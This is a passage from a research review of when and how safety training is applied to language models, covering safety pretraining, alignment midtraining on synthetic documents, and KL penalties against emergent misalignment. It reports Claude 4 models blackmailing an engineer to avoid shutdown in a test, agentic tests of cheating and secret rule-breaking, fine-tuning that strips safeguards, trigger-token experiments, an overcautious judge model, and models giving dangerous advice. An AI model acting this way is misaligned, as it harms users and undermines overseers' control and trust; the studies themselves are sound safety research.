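The advantage depended partly on the developer's control over later fine-tuning. In the main tests, the developer mixed about 30 original training examples into the new data and prompted the model to begin each answer with a verdict. Removing those two measures raised the attack success rate against the early-verdict model from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning, and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. Pretraining gives little protection against someone who has the weights and wants to remove the model's safeguards.

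These models are all small by current standards. Li and colleagues tested four sizes, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and early verdicts helped at every size. But the late-only model got rapidly better at recognising unsafe text as size increased, so the gap in that ability narrowed. A much larger model might learn to distinguish safe from unsafe text through post-training alone.

Adding more safety data during fine-tuning may not make up for starting safety training after pretraining. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), raising the share of safety examples above 5% of the fine-tuning data improved resistance to attacks only modestly, and values set in pretraining barely changed.

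In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried a more active form of early safety training. They had a stronger model judge possible continuations of pretraining text and rewarded the safer ones. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, safety improved by 14.4% relative to standard pretraining when they trained from scratch, and by 18.5% when they continued from a pretrained model. These results weaken the paper's suggestion that waiting until post-training may be too late, since a pretrained model could still gain as much from this kind of training. They do not show that starting later is better, because the two baselines differ.

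### When to begin

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when safety material entered pretraining. The material was the rewritten text, refusals and moral education from *Safety Pretraining*, with or without warning tags. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Three groups trained only on safe pages until the safety material was added, after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. A fourth group, labelled 100%, trained only on safe pages throughout. All the models then had the same safety fine-tuning, so the fourth group comes closest to adding safety only afterwards.

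The best time to introduce the safety material depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary sampling from the ten most likely tokens at each step, base and chat models were safest when the material was introduced 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. After fine-tuning on mathematics, 20% was safest. With SafeBeam, introducing the material from the beginning was safest at all three stages.

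SafeBeam needs accurate estimates of how likely the warning tag is to come next, and a model trained with the tag from the start gets more examples linking it to unsafe text. Consistent with this, a linear classifier using final-layer activations separated safe from unsafe passages most accurately in the models that had the tags from the start.

Ordinary sampling never uses that estimate, so it may not benefit from better-separated activations. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model may gain from learning general language and facts first, then building safety into concepts it already has. One result is also an exception to the simple rule for SafeBeam. When attackers searched for strings of characters that would make the model comply, models with SafeBeam resisted better if the safety material had started 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining.

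An early start did not reduce capability. The scores are percentages on seven tests:

| Test | Start at 0% | Start at 20% | Start at 60% | Safe pages only (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 12.7 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| GSM8K | 7.4 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 42.9 | 43.5 | 41.8 | 42.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 19.7 | 22.9 | 21.1 | 21.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 42.6 | 39.8 | 41.6 | 42.8 |
| PIQA | 76.6 | 76.0 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
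| Winogrande | 58.8 | 58.7 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Average | 37.2 | 36.7 | 35.6 | 36.1 |

TriviaQA accounts for more than half of the difference in average score between starting at 0% and at 60%. This is probably because the rewritten pages contain facts that the safe pages lack, so models that saw the rewritten pages for longer learned more.

An earlier start also means more safety material in total. Sam and colleagues argue that timing must matter too, because safety did not rise steadily with the amount of material. But the differences between starting points could be due to chance, since pretraining runs vary and the paper's error bars for ordinary sampling cover only repeated sampling from a model, not repeated pretraining. The advantage of starting at 20% rather than 0% is therefore less certain than the finding that safe pages alone work poorly, which *Safety Pretraining* also reported.

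### Classifiers and changes of mind

All these methods teach the model what a classifier labels unsafe. Korbak and colleagues used the same classifier to label the training text and to score the result, so part of the thirteenfold reduction could come from the model learning what the classifier misses. Maini and colleagues tested several language models as judges and found some of them badly overcautious. Llama 3.1 8B gave a danger score of 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. Maini and colleagues rejected it as a judge, but the two classifiers they chose also marked some harmless pages as unsafe.

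A reward model used in post-training makes similar mistakes, but the developer can correct it and repeat a comparatively short training run. Correcting the definition of "unsafe" after pretraining means relabelling the text and pretraining again. Rewriting the text requires further computation. Generating 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about $1.6\times10^{21}$ operations, roughly a quarter of what it takes to pretrain a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens.

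There is a case for putting only stable prohibitions into pretraining and leaving other safety objectives for later training, when a developer can still revise them. Developers already combine the two stages. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and personal data out of the pretraining data, followed by a separate round of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for safety.

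Shang and colleagues found a way to reuse early safety training without repeating it for every model. They had a standard model write responses to safety prompts and penalised its KL divergence from SafeLM, a safer model, on those responses, while also training it on ordinary chats. The penalty has the same form as an anchor, but the reference is SafeLM instead of an earlier version of the standard model. This avoids the problem of preserving the unwanted behaviour, because SafeLM has less of it.

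After fine-tuning on mathematics, attacks on the resulting SmolLM2 succeeded 5.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% after ordinary safety training, and its capability was about the same. Training on SafeLM's own responses gave 15.5%, no better than ordinary safety training. The method also helped Llama models, though less. Attack success was 11.6% instead of 18.7% for the model with 3 billion parameters, and 11.9% instead of 16.7% for the one with 8 billion.

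A developer could therefore revise the goal by pretraining a new small reference model and distilling it into larger models. But the distilled protection was weaker than SafeLM's. Once harmful examples made up 20% of the later fine-tuning data, the distilled SmolLM2 was no safer than one with ordinary safety training, while SafeLM still complied with only 23% of harmful requests.

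## Whether values taught before post-training survive it

When a developer adds a goal early, every later stage of training can damage the behaviour it produced. This risk applies to what a model learns from safety text and tags in pretraining, and to broader values, such as honesty or accepting oversight, which developers now try to teach before any assistant training.

The usual way to teach a model values before post-training is to train it on synthetic documents that describe how AI systems behave. Another language model writes these as news articles, research papers, company memos or short stories, and the model being trained learns to predict their text as it did in pretraining. Developers mostly do this in midtraining. The documents describe the assistant from outside and can give its reasons, whereas example conversations show what an assistant says to one user. The loss covers every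 word of a document, but usually only the assistant's replies in a conversation. Developers hope the model learns what sort of assistant it is meant to be and behaves that way in situations that no example conversation covered.

There is some evidence that the format of the training material matters. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, taught Anthropic's models the content of the company's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave. They trained some models on documents and others on the same material rewritten as questions and answers. The models trained on documents learned the facts better and made up fewer answers, but the difference was much smaller on open-ended questions about values.

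### Alignment Pretraining

The most thorough test of documents introduced before post-training is *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice, Radmard and colleagues. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For one model, about 1% of the data at both stages consisted of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. For a second, the AI in the documents behaves badly. The other two models had no synthetic documents, and one of them also had most of the ordinary web text about AI filtered out of its training data.

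The test of values had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions, one of which involved something like deception or avoiding shutdown. The documents covered the situations in 2,671 of these questions, with about 2,800 documents showing good behavior for each. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
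|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Each question has two options, so guessing gives 50%, and the ordinary model, at 45%, had little preference between good and bad behaviour. The good documents gave it a strong preference for good behaviour, which carried over to questions that no document covered.

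All four models then had the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. When a system prompt told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with good documents 9%. Post-training did not erase the difference, but its safety examples dealt mostly with users asking for harmful help and hardly at all with deception or power-seeking by the AI, so little in it competed with the early values. Surprisingly, the model with bad documents also ended up better than the ordinary one.

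Tice and colleagues also tried adding the good documents late. They trained one model on 500 million tokens of them during midtraining only, roughly the last 10% of base training. They trained another on the same amount in a short extra stage after midtraining, mixed half and half with replayed text. Before post-training, documents added later changed the model's choices more. After post-training, the model trained on documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, and the one trained on them only in the extra stage did so 15.2% of the time. With one training run each, that gap could easily be chance, and the late method used about a tenth of the documents. A developer can therefore start from an existing base model and get most of the benefit, and can revise the documents without pretraining again.

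The cost in capability was modest on average but uneven. These are scores in per cent after post-training:

| Good documents added | General knowledge (MMLU) | School science (ARC-Easy) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Physical common sense (PIQA) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 49 |
| Throughout | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| Midtraining only | 47 | 83 | 37 | 58 | 47 |
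| After midtraining | 47 | 83 | 36 | 63 | 47 |

Tice and colleagues call this drop in performance minimal. A drop of 11 points on two of the tests seems more than minimal, though they did not have the budget for repeat runs to measure how much of it was noise.

### OpenAI's test with reasoning training

Commercial models go through far more reinforcement learning than these did. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy of the pretrained model on 230,000 of the good documents (about 340 million tokens), trained a second on the same number of bad documents, and left a third as it was. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training that could hide or amplify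 the effect of the documents.

The results depended on how much a test resembled the documents. On the original multiple-choice questions, the good documents still led to the best scores and the bad ones to the worst, but all three models scored well and the gaps were smaller than in the first study. On seven chat tests, on topics such as deception and compliance with the company's published rules for its models, both sets of documents led to scores at least as good as having none. The two sets led to similar scores on five of the seven tests, and the bad documents led to the better score on one of the other two.

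The three models were indistinguishable on average in the agentic tests, where a model uses tools and might cheat on an impossible coding task or secretly break a rule. The model trained on good documents did best on two of these tests and worst on another.

OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind make failures of alignment more salient to a model, which may help it learn good behaviour from later training. That would also explain why bad documents helped after post-training in the first study. The researchers are cautious about their negative result because they tried only one kind of document, 340 million tokens may have been too few, and the effects of inserting documents earlier might last longer. The documents might also make a model better at noticing that it is being tested, in which case even the positive results would overstate the change in its values.

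One of the researchers behind the original documents replied that the results were partly encouraging. The multiple-choice effect had survived heavy reinforcement learning, chat behaviour had improved, especially early in that training, and the documents had helped on some of the agentic tests closest to them. The researcher conceded that moving from descriptions to agentic behaviour is hard, and agreed that most of the effect probably came from salience. But the dataset had taken about three days to make, for a narrower experiment, so the researcher thought better documents might do much more.

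These results leave open whether reinforcement learning erased values that the model had acquired or whether the documents never affected its agentic behaviour. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since the later training contained no lessons about alignment.

### The trading-ship task

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) directly studies conflict between the two stages. It uses a fictional world in which an AI clerk assigns trading runs to ships' crews. The clerk can follow a charter, which shares out work by fixed rules that don't mention cost, or pick the crew with the lowest total price. Because the world is fictional, the model has few biases about it from pretraining.

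Each model was midtrained on documents about clerks who follow the charter, documents about clerks who maximise profit, or unrelated text as a control. Each kind of document came with an equal amount of ordinary replayed text. After general instruction training, every model was fine-tuned on 8,192 examples of the task in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest. The models were then tested on cases where the charter and the lowest price favoured different crews. A second version of the fine-tuning replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with such conflicting cases, in which the clerk took the cheapest crew.

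The results below are for GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that were for the charter's crew, then the percentage for the cheapest crew. The remaining answers were for other crews or were unreadable.

| Midtraining | Before the task examples | After examples that fit both motives | After 2% favoured the cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|---|
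| Unrelated text | 16 / 7 | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 |
| Charter, 190 million tokens | 33 / 14 | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 |
| Charter, 1 billion tokens | 38 / 13 | 89 / 8 | 17 / 78 |

When the examples fitted both motives, midtraining determined which one the model adopted. With 164 contrary examples, charter choices fell from 90% to 13%, and five times as much midtraining raised that only to 17%. Smaller Gemma models showed the same pattern.

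The 2% of examples in which the motives conflicted all favoured profit, and the other 98% contained no information about which motive was right. Some of the effect of midtraining survived. Before training on the conflicting examples, the odds of choosing the charter's crew over the cheapest were about 19 times as high in the midtrained model as in the control, and afterwards they were still about 3 times as high. If midtraining worked like a fixed prior belief and the examples like evidence, the ratio would have stayed at 19, so the later stage weakened the effect of midtraining as well as outweighing it.

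The result was less one-sided in the opposite conflict. When 2% of the examples favoured the charter, the model midtrained on profit chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%, and followed the charter 38% of the time. Baines and colleagues describe this as a reversal too, but the cheapest crew was still the model's most common choice. The control model, given the same examples, chose the cheapest crew only 9% of the time.

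A developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change. The two charter-trained models, one trained with the conflicting examples and one without, showed equal knowledge of the charter and were about equally likely to express a preference for following rules over making a profit.

Most of these figures come from a single training run in a simple, invented task, so the exact percentages should not be applied to other settings. The paper also includes a more realistic replication, in which midtraining protected the model, but only against small amounts of bad data. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was midtrained on a specification of good behaviour, fine-tuned on matching examples, and tested for harmful actions as an agent. With no conflicting examples, it misbehaved 6% of the time. With 2% conflicting examples, it misbehaved 31% of the time, compared with 65%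 for a model without the midtraining. With 20%, it misbehaved 67% of the time, the same rate as the original chat model.

### What later training leaves open

All this suggests that post-training mostly determines a model's behavior where it contains evidence about how to behave, and that early training mainly influences whatever post-training leaves open.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found something similar within post-training. They tracked the stances of Llama and Qwen models on topics such as immigration and abortion. SFT quickly moved the stances towards those in its data. Preference training on two popular datasets then changed them much less. The preferred and rejected answers in those datasets differ mostly in style and rarely in values, so they contain little evidence about which stance to take.

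Anthropic's experience is also consistent with this. In a test scenario, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat. In their account, a model acting with tools fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories were about blackmail.

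In a smaller model, the gains from the constitution documents also lasted through reinforcement learning. This is the best evidence that early values can survive, but the reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged. The result shows that early values last when later training agrees with them, which is much easier than surviving a conflict, so it does not contradict the OpenAI result.

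In the charter experiments, midtraining helped models follow rules that later training never demonstrated, but not reliably. The charter has seven rules for choosing a crew, and Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that demonstrated only five of them. On cases decided by the other two, GLM-4.5-Air made the right choice 53% of the time with charter midtraining and 19% without. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

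Even this benefit came partly from worked examples in the documents. In a 12-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on cases that fit both motives, the usual documents raised charter choices from 22% to 65%, while documents that only described the rules in general terms raised them to 37%. This weakens the case for the method, because its main attraction was that it might teach behaviour nobody can demonstrate.

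The method of later training matters too. Baines and colleagues replaced the supervised examples with reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous cases, using a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model. Midtraining had raised charter choices under supervised fine-tuning by 34 percentage points according to the main text, or 20 according to the full results. Under reinforcement learning without written reasoning, it raised them by only 8. When the model reasoned first, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. The reward did not favor profit, since following the charter and seeking profit both earned full reward on the ambiguous training cases.

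Later training can also weaken earlier learning that it doesn't address. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues midtrained models on an invented programming language and then fine-tuned them on code that used four of its unusual rules. GLM-4.5-Air's use of four other rules, which the fine-tuning examples neither used nor contradicted, fell from 75% to 50%.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that unrelated chat data can have the same effect. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,500 documents linking AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another copy on a similar number of chat examples. On a test of moral reasoning about animals, the document model scored 77% and the chat model 40%. After further training on 5,000 ordinary chat examples unrelated to animals, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%. The document model's initial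 lead is hard to interpret because it had trained on about 27 times as many relevant tokens. It is clearer that the lead disappeared, which conflicts with the persistence that Tice and colleagues found. Brazilek and Tidmarsh think the order of training may be responsible, because they added their documents to a model that was already a chat assistant.

Early training can also affect what a model learns from bad examples later. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, invented a token and midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents saying that AIs may misbehave for research purposes when this token is present. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. It gave such advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but no midtraining.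 Broader misbehaviour fell from 41% to 17%.

However, the developer has to know which data is bad in order to label it, and the result did not replicate reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Telling the model during fine-tuning that it is an assistant that gives harmful advice worked at least as well and needed no midtraining.

### Would an anchor protect the earlier values?

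An obvious remedy is to anchor post-training to the midtrained model, but none of the three main studies compared post-training with and without such an anchor. The DPO stage in *Alignment Pretraining* uses a reference model, but that model is taken after SFT and so already includes any damage from SFT.

The closest test is in *Value Drifts*. Bhatia and colleagues generated two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it, and marked either the supporting or the opposing answers as preferred. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on this data with three methods. One of these, PPO with a KL penalty towards the SFT model, left the model's support for immigration almost unchanged, whichever side was marked as preferred. The stronger the penalty, the less the model drifted.

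So an anchor can hold a model's values in place, but here it did so by preventing the model from learning the new preference at all. The results from the other two methods make it even harder to credit the anchor. With data that favoured support, DPO, which also has a reference, raised support by 53 percentage points, while SimPO, a similar method with no reference, raised it by only 15. The values also came from SFT rather than from earlier documents.

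When later data conflicts with earlier values, it is hard to preserve those values without hurting performance on the new task. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that, in a sweep of KL penalties during narrow fine-tuning, the strongest penalty cut misaligned answers from 29.6% to 3.6% but lowered accuracy on the new task by 12.3 points. The natural alternative is to mix the earlier documents into post-training. Song and colleagues found that this worked better than a KL penalty, but they measured knowledge and skills, which may not behave like values.

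The trading-ship results point to a more basic difficulty with anchoring. Before training on the task examples, the charter-trained model and the control model both chose the charter's crew a little over twice as often as the cheapest crew. Midtraining had given the charter-trained model a disposition that hardly showed in this comparison until later training brought it out. If the reference policy is taken before that later training and behaves much like a model that never saw the documents, anchoring to its outputs would preserve almost nothing of the new value.

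It would make more sense to fine-tune on a small set of carefully checked examples until the value shows in the model's behaviour, and only then freeze the reference for the larger, messier later stages. In the trading-ship task, that would mean anchoring to the model that chose the charter's crew 90% of the time. The anchor would also have to cover prompts where following the charter and following the price lead to different answers. On all other prompts, the two motives produce the same answer, so the penalty would be the same for both.

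## Protecting existing values during narrow fine-tuning: a KL penalty or mixed-in data

None of the midtraining studies tested whether an anchor protects a model's values during post-training, but several research groups have tested this for values that a finished chat model already shows. Some also compared the anchor with mixed-in data. The groups fine-tune the model on something narrow that damages its general behavior, and try to prevent the damage with a small set of well-behaved answers. They either mix these answers into the training data or anchor the model with a KL penalty, ideally computed on the same answers.

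The damage in most of these experiments is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

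These experiments usually treat bad behaviour in one domain as the new skill. The method works if a model learns to give harmful medical advice, for example, but still behaves well elsewhere. The harmful advice stands in for behaviour that a developer might want in only one context, such as assertiveness in a model that manages workers.

### Selective Generalization

In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods for fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. The protective data was about 300 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat (an appendix gives 221). They kept this set small and incomplete on purpose, because no developer can cover every situation in which a model might misbehave. A language model scored answers to general questions from 0 to 100. Answers below 80 counted as misaligned, because the original model never scored lower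 than that.

The methods were mixing (with or without extra weight on the protective examples), a KL penalty on those examples, a penalty on changes to the model's internal activations, gradient projection, DPO, and two restrictions on low-rank updates. Mixing without extra weight left the model slightly less aligned than no protection. Adding the weight improved alignment, but the model learned less of the medical task. The KL penalty and DPO best balanced alignment against learning the task, though neither eliminated the trade-off. DPO trained on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, but the comparison kept the total number of samples equal. Results varied little between runs.

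The second experiment trained Gemma, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on harmless-looking mathematics. Some examples asked for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In others, the user always proposed a correct answer and asked for confirmation. The model got better at arithmetic but also became sycophantic, confirming wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly when asked directly. The protective examples showed an assistant correcting false claims about capital cities.

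In this setting, gradient projection did best, and the KL and activation penalties also looked promising. But even with six runs per method, the 95% confidence intervals were wide, including for training without protection, so the ranking is weak evidence. The main support for using a KL penalty over mixed-in data comes from the medical experiment.

### Why 300 examples protect so little

Azarbal and colleagues attribute the failure of plain mixing to overfitting. Once a model can reproduce the protective answers, the loss on them is close to zero and they barely influence training. An 8-billion-parameter model can memorise 300 answers without keeping the general disposition behind them. Multiplying their loss by a larger factor increases their influence until then, but it also pulls shared parameters away from the medical task.

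The same overfitting appeared in a toy problem, in which Gemma learned to name a colour when given a point and a trigger word from one of seven categories, such as foods, animals or random strings. Further training then reversed the colours for words about positive emotions only, and accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding one word from another category to the training data, paired with 20 points, usually restored the right colours for that word and almost nothing else. With five words from one category, accuracy also recovered in some categories that the added data did not cover. It recovered most slowly for words about negative emotions, the category closest in meaning to the reversed one.

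A KL penalty is harder to satisfy by memorising than mixed-in data is. Suppose the original model begins a reply with "Sure" 50% of the time, "Yes" 30% and "Well" 20%, and the protective answer begins with "Well". Training on mixed-in data pushes "Well" towards 100%, where the KL divergence from the original would be 1.61 nats. The penalty holds all three probabilities where they were. It does the same for every possible token at every position in the answer, so each example carries far more information about the original model than its words alone.

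A commenter on *Selective Generalization* found the gap between KL and mixing surprising. A KL penalty is equivalent to replaying self-generated text, so if the original model had written the protective answers, the penalty should act like a larger share of the same data. Azarbal and colleagues replied that the original model hadn't written them. They came from a preference dataset, in which some "preferred" answers are better than the alternative but not especially good. Mixing teaches the model to write those answers, whereas the KL penalty uses them only as contexts, as in the Verilog experiment.

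The reply is plausible, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the equivalence also requires fresh samples. A model can memorise 300 fixed answers even if it wrote them itself. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) provides related evidence from adding safety without losing reasoning ability. Training on a model's fresh answers, with a frozen copy supplying full token probabilities as targets, gave a better trade-off than training on fixed answers the model had written earlier. The two methods differed in both the freshness of the answers and the kind of target, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

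### Bad medical advice and nothing else

The KL penalty also did better in an independent experiment with medical advice. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

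Mixing in good advice from other fields did not produce a model that regularly gave bad medical advice without being broadly misaligned. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. When the share was a twelfth, general misalignment fell to zero, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. With a KL penalty on advice in other fields, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

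The KL penalty used both good and bad advice, which GPT-4o had written to match the medical examples. Mixing the bad advice into the training data would have taught the model to write it, but including it in the KL penalty lets the penalty also cover conversations that have already started to go wrong.

Soligo and colleagues also investigated why models tend to become broadly misaligned. They found that the broadly misaligned solution fitted the medical data better than the narrow one, and with smaller weight changes. When they removed the penalty and continued training the narrow models on the medical data, the models became broadly misaligned. So the penalty has to stay in place during any later training on the same data.

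### A ranking that favours mixing

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four datasets of about 5,400 examples each, containing insecure code or subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. As a defense, they either added 5% ordinary instruction data from the public WildGuardMix collection or applied a KL penalty.

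Their best method selects the protective examples. It scores each candidate by how much worse a set of deliberately misaligned models predicts the answer than the aligned model does:

$$s=\frac{L_{\text{misaligned}}-L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}}+\varepsilon}$$

Each $L$ is the average loss per token of the answer, and $\varepsilon$ keeps very small losses from dominating the ranking. The misaligned models come from other domains, so the method can be used without knowing in advance which harmful data will arrive. Refusals scored highly, but training on them made answers to general questions less coherent, so Kaczér and colleagues removed them.

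The table gives average percentages over the four datasets. "Broad" is misalignment on general questions, and "narrow" is the bad behaviour in its own domain, which the model is supposed to learn.

| Protection | 7B: broad | 7B: incoherent | 7B: narrow | 32B: broad | 32B: incoherent | 32B: narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 30.3 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 18.7 |
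| 5% random examples | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 41.2 |
| 5%, answers by the original model | 2.4 | 12.9 | 37.2 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 42.9 |
| 5% selected examples | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 40.7 |

(For the 7B model with its own answers, the paper's main results appear to repeat the 20% runs. These figures come from its separate results for 5%.)

The KL penalty suppressed broad misalignment about as well as the mixtures, and in the 32B model it did better than any of the 5% mixtures. It also produced the most coherent answers. Kaczér and colleagues rank it lower because it roughly halved the narrow behaviour, which mixing hardly affected. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences between the mixtures mean little.

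The row with the original model's own answers is relevant to the objection to *Selective Generalization*. Having the original model write the answers made them more coherent but barely changed broad misalignment. So who wrote the answers probably isn't enough to explain why mixing failed in the earlier study. The poor quality of that study's protective answers and the richer targets of a KL penalty remain likely causes.

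### What the KL penalty impeded

Kaczér and colleagues also tested harmless tasks. In one, they changed the meanings of arithmetic symbols, for example swapping plus and times so that 4 + 2 equals 8. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on three versions of this task. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training.

The formula for the loss does not predict such a complete failure. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$ and forward KL, the minimum gives the trained token a probability of

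$$\pi(y)=\frac{1+\lambda\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{1+\lambda}$$

At the strength they used, 0.1, this is 91% even for a token the original model would never produce. With reverse KL, it is about 69% for a token to which the original model gives a one-in-a-million chance. The model may have been far from the minimum after one pass through the data, or the software may have scaled the penalty differently from the main loss. They chose this strength on the misalignment datasets and report no other for the symbol task, so a weaker penalty might have worked.

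Performance fell less on other tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 90.7% without a penalty and 87.7% with a penalty of strength 0.1. At strength 1 it reached 61.3%, below its starting accuracy of 66.3%. Mixing in 20% of ordinary data gave an accuracy of 93.7%.

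### Where the penalty applies

The most important difference between the studies is the text on which they computed the penalty. Azarbal and colleagues used the protective examples, Soligo and colleagues used advice outside medicine, and Kaczér and colleagues used the harmful training examples. Penalizing the model on those harmful examples directly opposes the new behaviour, because the original model would not have given those answers.

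Varying the strength of the KL penalty in the 7B model shows this effect. At a strength of 0.03, the narrow behaviour stayed at 34%, but broad misalignment was still 11%. At 0.3, broad misalignment nearly disappeared, but the narrow behaviour fell to 5%. No setting kept the narrow behaviour while preventing broad misalignment, as Soligo and colleagues did with a penalty on data from other fields. *In-Training Defenses* is therefore good evidence against anchoring on the new task's data, but it doesn't show that mixing in protective examples works better than applying a KL penalty to those same examples.

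*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) avoids much of this conflict by anchoring only some of the model's internal features. Ustaomeroglu and Qu identified 20 features that could both induce and reverse misalignment in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and penalised fine-tuning only for moving them in the harmful direction. Averaged over six kinds of bad advice or insecure code, misalignment fell by 93% while the narrow behaviour fell by about 4%, a better trade-off than with an output KL penalty. However, misalignment gradually returned with more training passes, apparently through features that the penalty did not cover.

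### Quantity, selection and coverage

The number of mixed-in examples does not explain why mixing worked for Kaczér and colleagues but failed for Azarbal and colleagues. It worked with 270 examples (5% of 5,400), about as many as in the set that failed. Within *In-Training Defenses*, the number did matter. Broad misalignment in the 7B model was 10.1% with 54 random examples, 2.2% with 270 and 0.4% with 2,700.

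Selection helped, but less consistently. With 270 examples, it more than halved the remaining misalignment in the 7B model. In the 32B model, it reduced misalignment only from 5.2% to 4.5%, and selection without removing refusals raised it to 11.3%. With 2,700 examples, selection reduced misalignment from 1.0% to 0.3%.

Data coverage and quality are more likely explanations for the difference between the studies. WildGuardMix contains answers to harmless requests from many domains, while *Selective Generalization* used a narrower dataset of doubtful quality. When Azarbal and colleagues mixed in a more diverse safety dataset, it protected the model better. In the mathematics experiment, only protective examples about common divisors, not corrections about capital cities, prevented sycophancy on that topic.

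A large amount of general safety data may not make up for poor coverage. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that behaved badly on privacy questions after fine-tuning on research tasks, even though the training answers were acceptable. Mixing in 500 to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably prevent this in any of four models. Adding more did not consistently help, even when the safety examples outnumbered the task data four to one.

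The two studies also scored misalignment differently. *In-Training Defenses* counted only coherent answers that scored below 30 out of 100, while *Selective Generalization* used a cut-off of 80. A mildly bad answer scoring 50 would therefore count as misaligned only in *Selective Generalization*, which makes mixing look more effective in *In-Training Defenses*. Small sets can also mislead. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to repair misaligned models almost at once, but the effect came largely from differences in answer length.

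### Misalignment that ordinary questions miss

Mixing can also make misalignment depend on cues from the training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers. On the standard questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

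The cue can also be unrelated to code. In another dataset, recipes contained a poisonous ingredient only if they also contained fish. The model trained on these recipes gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, but never to a user bored on a road trip.

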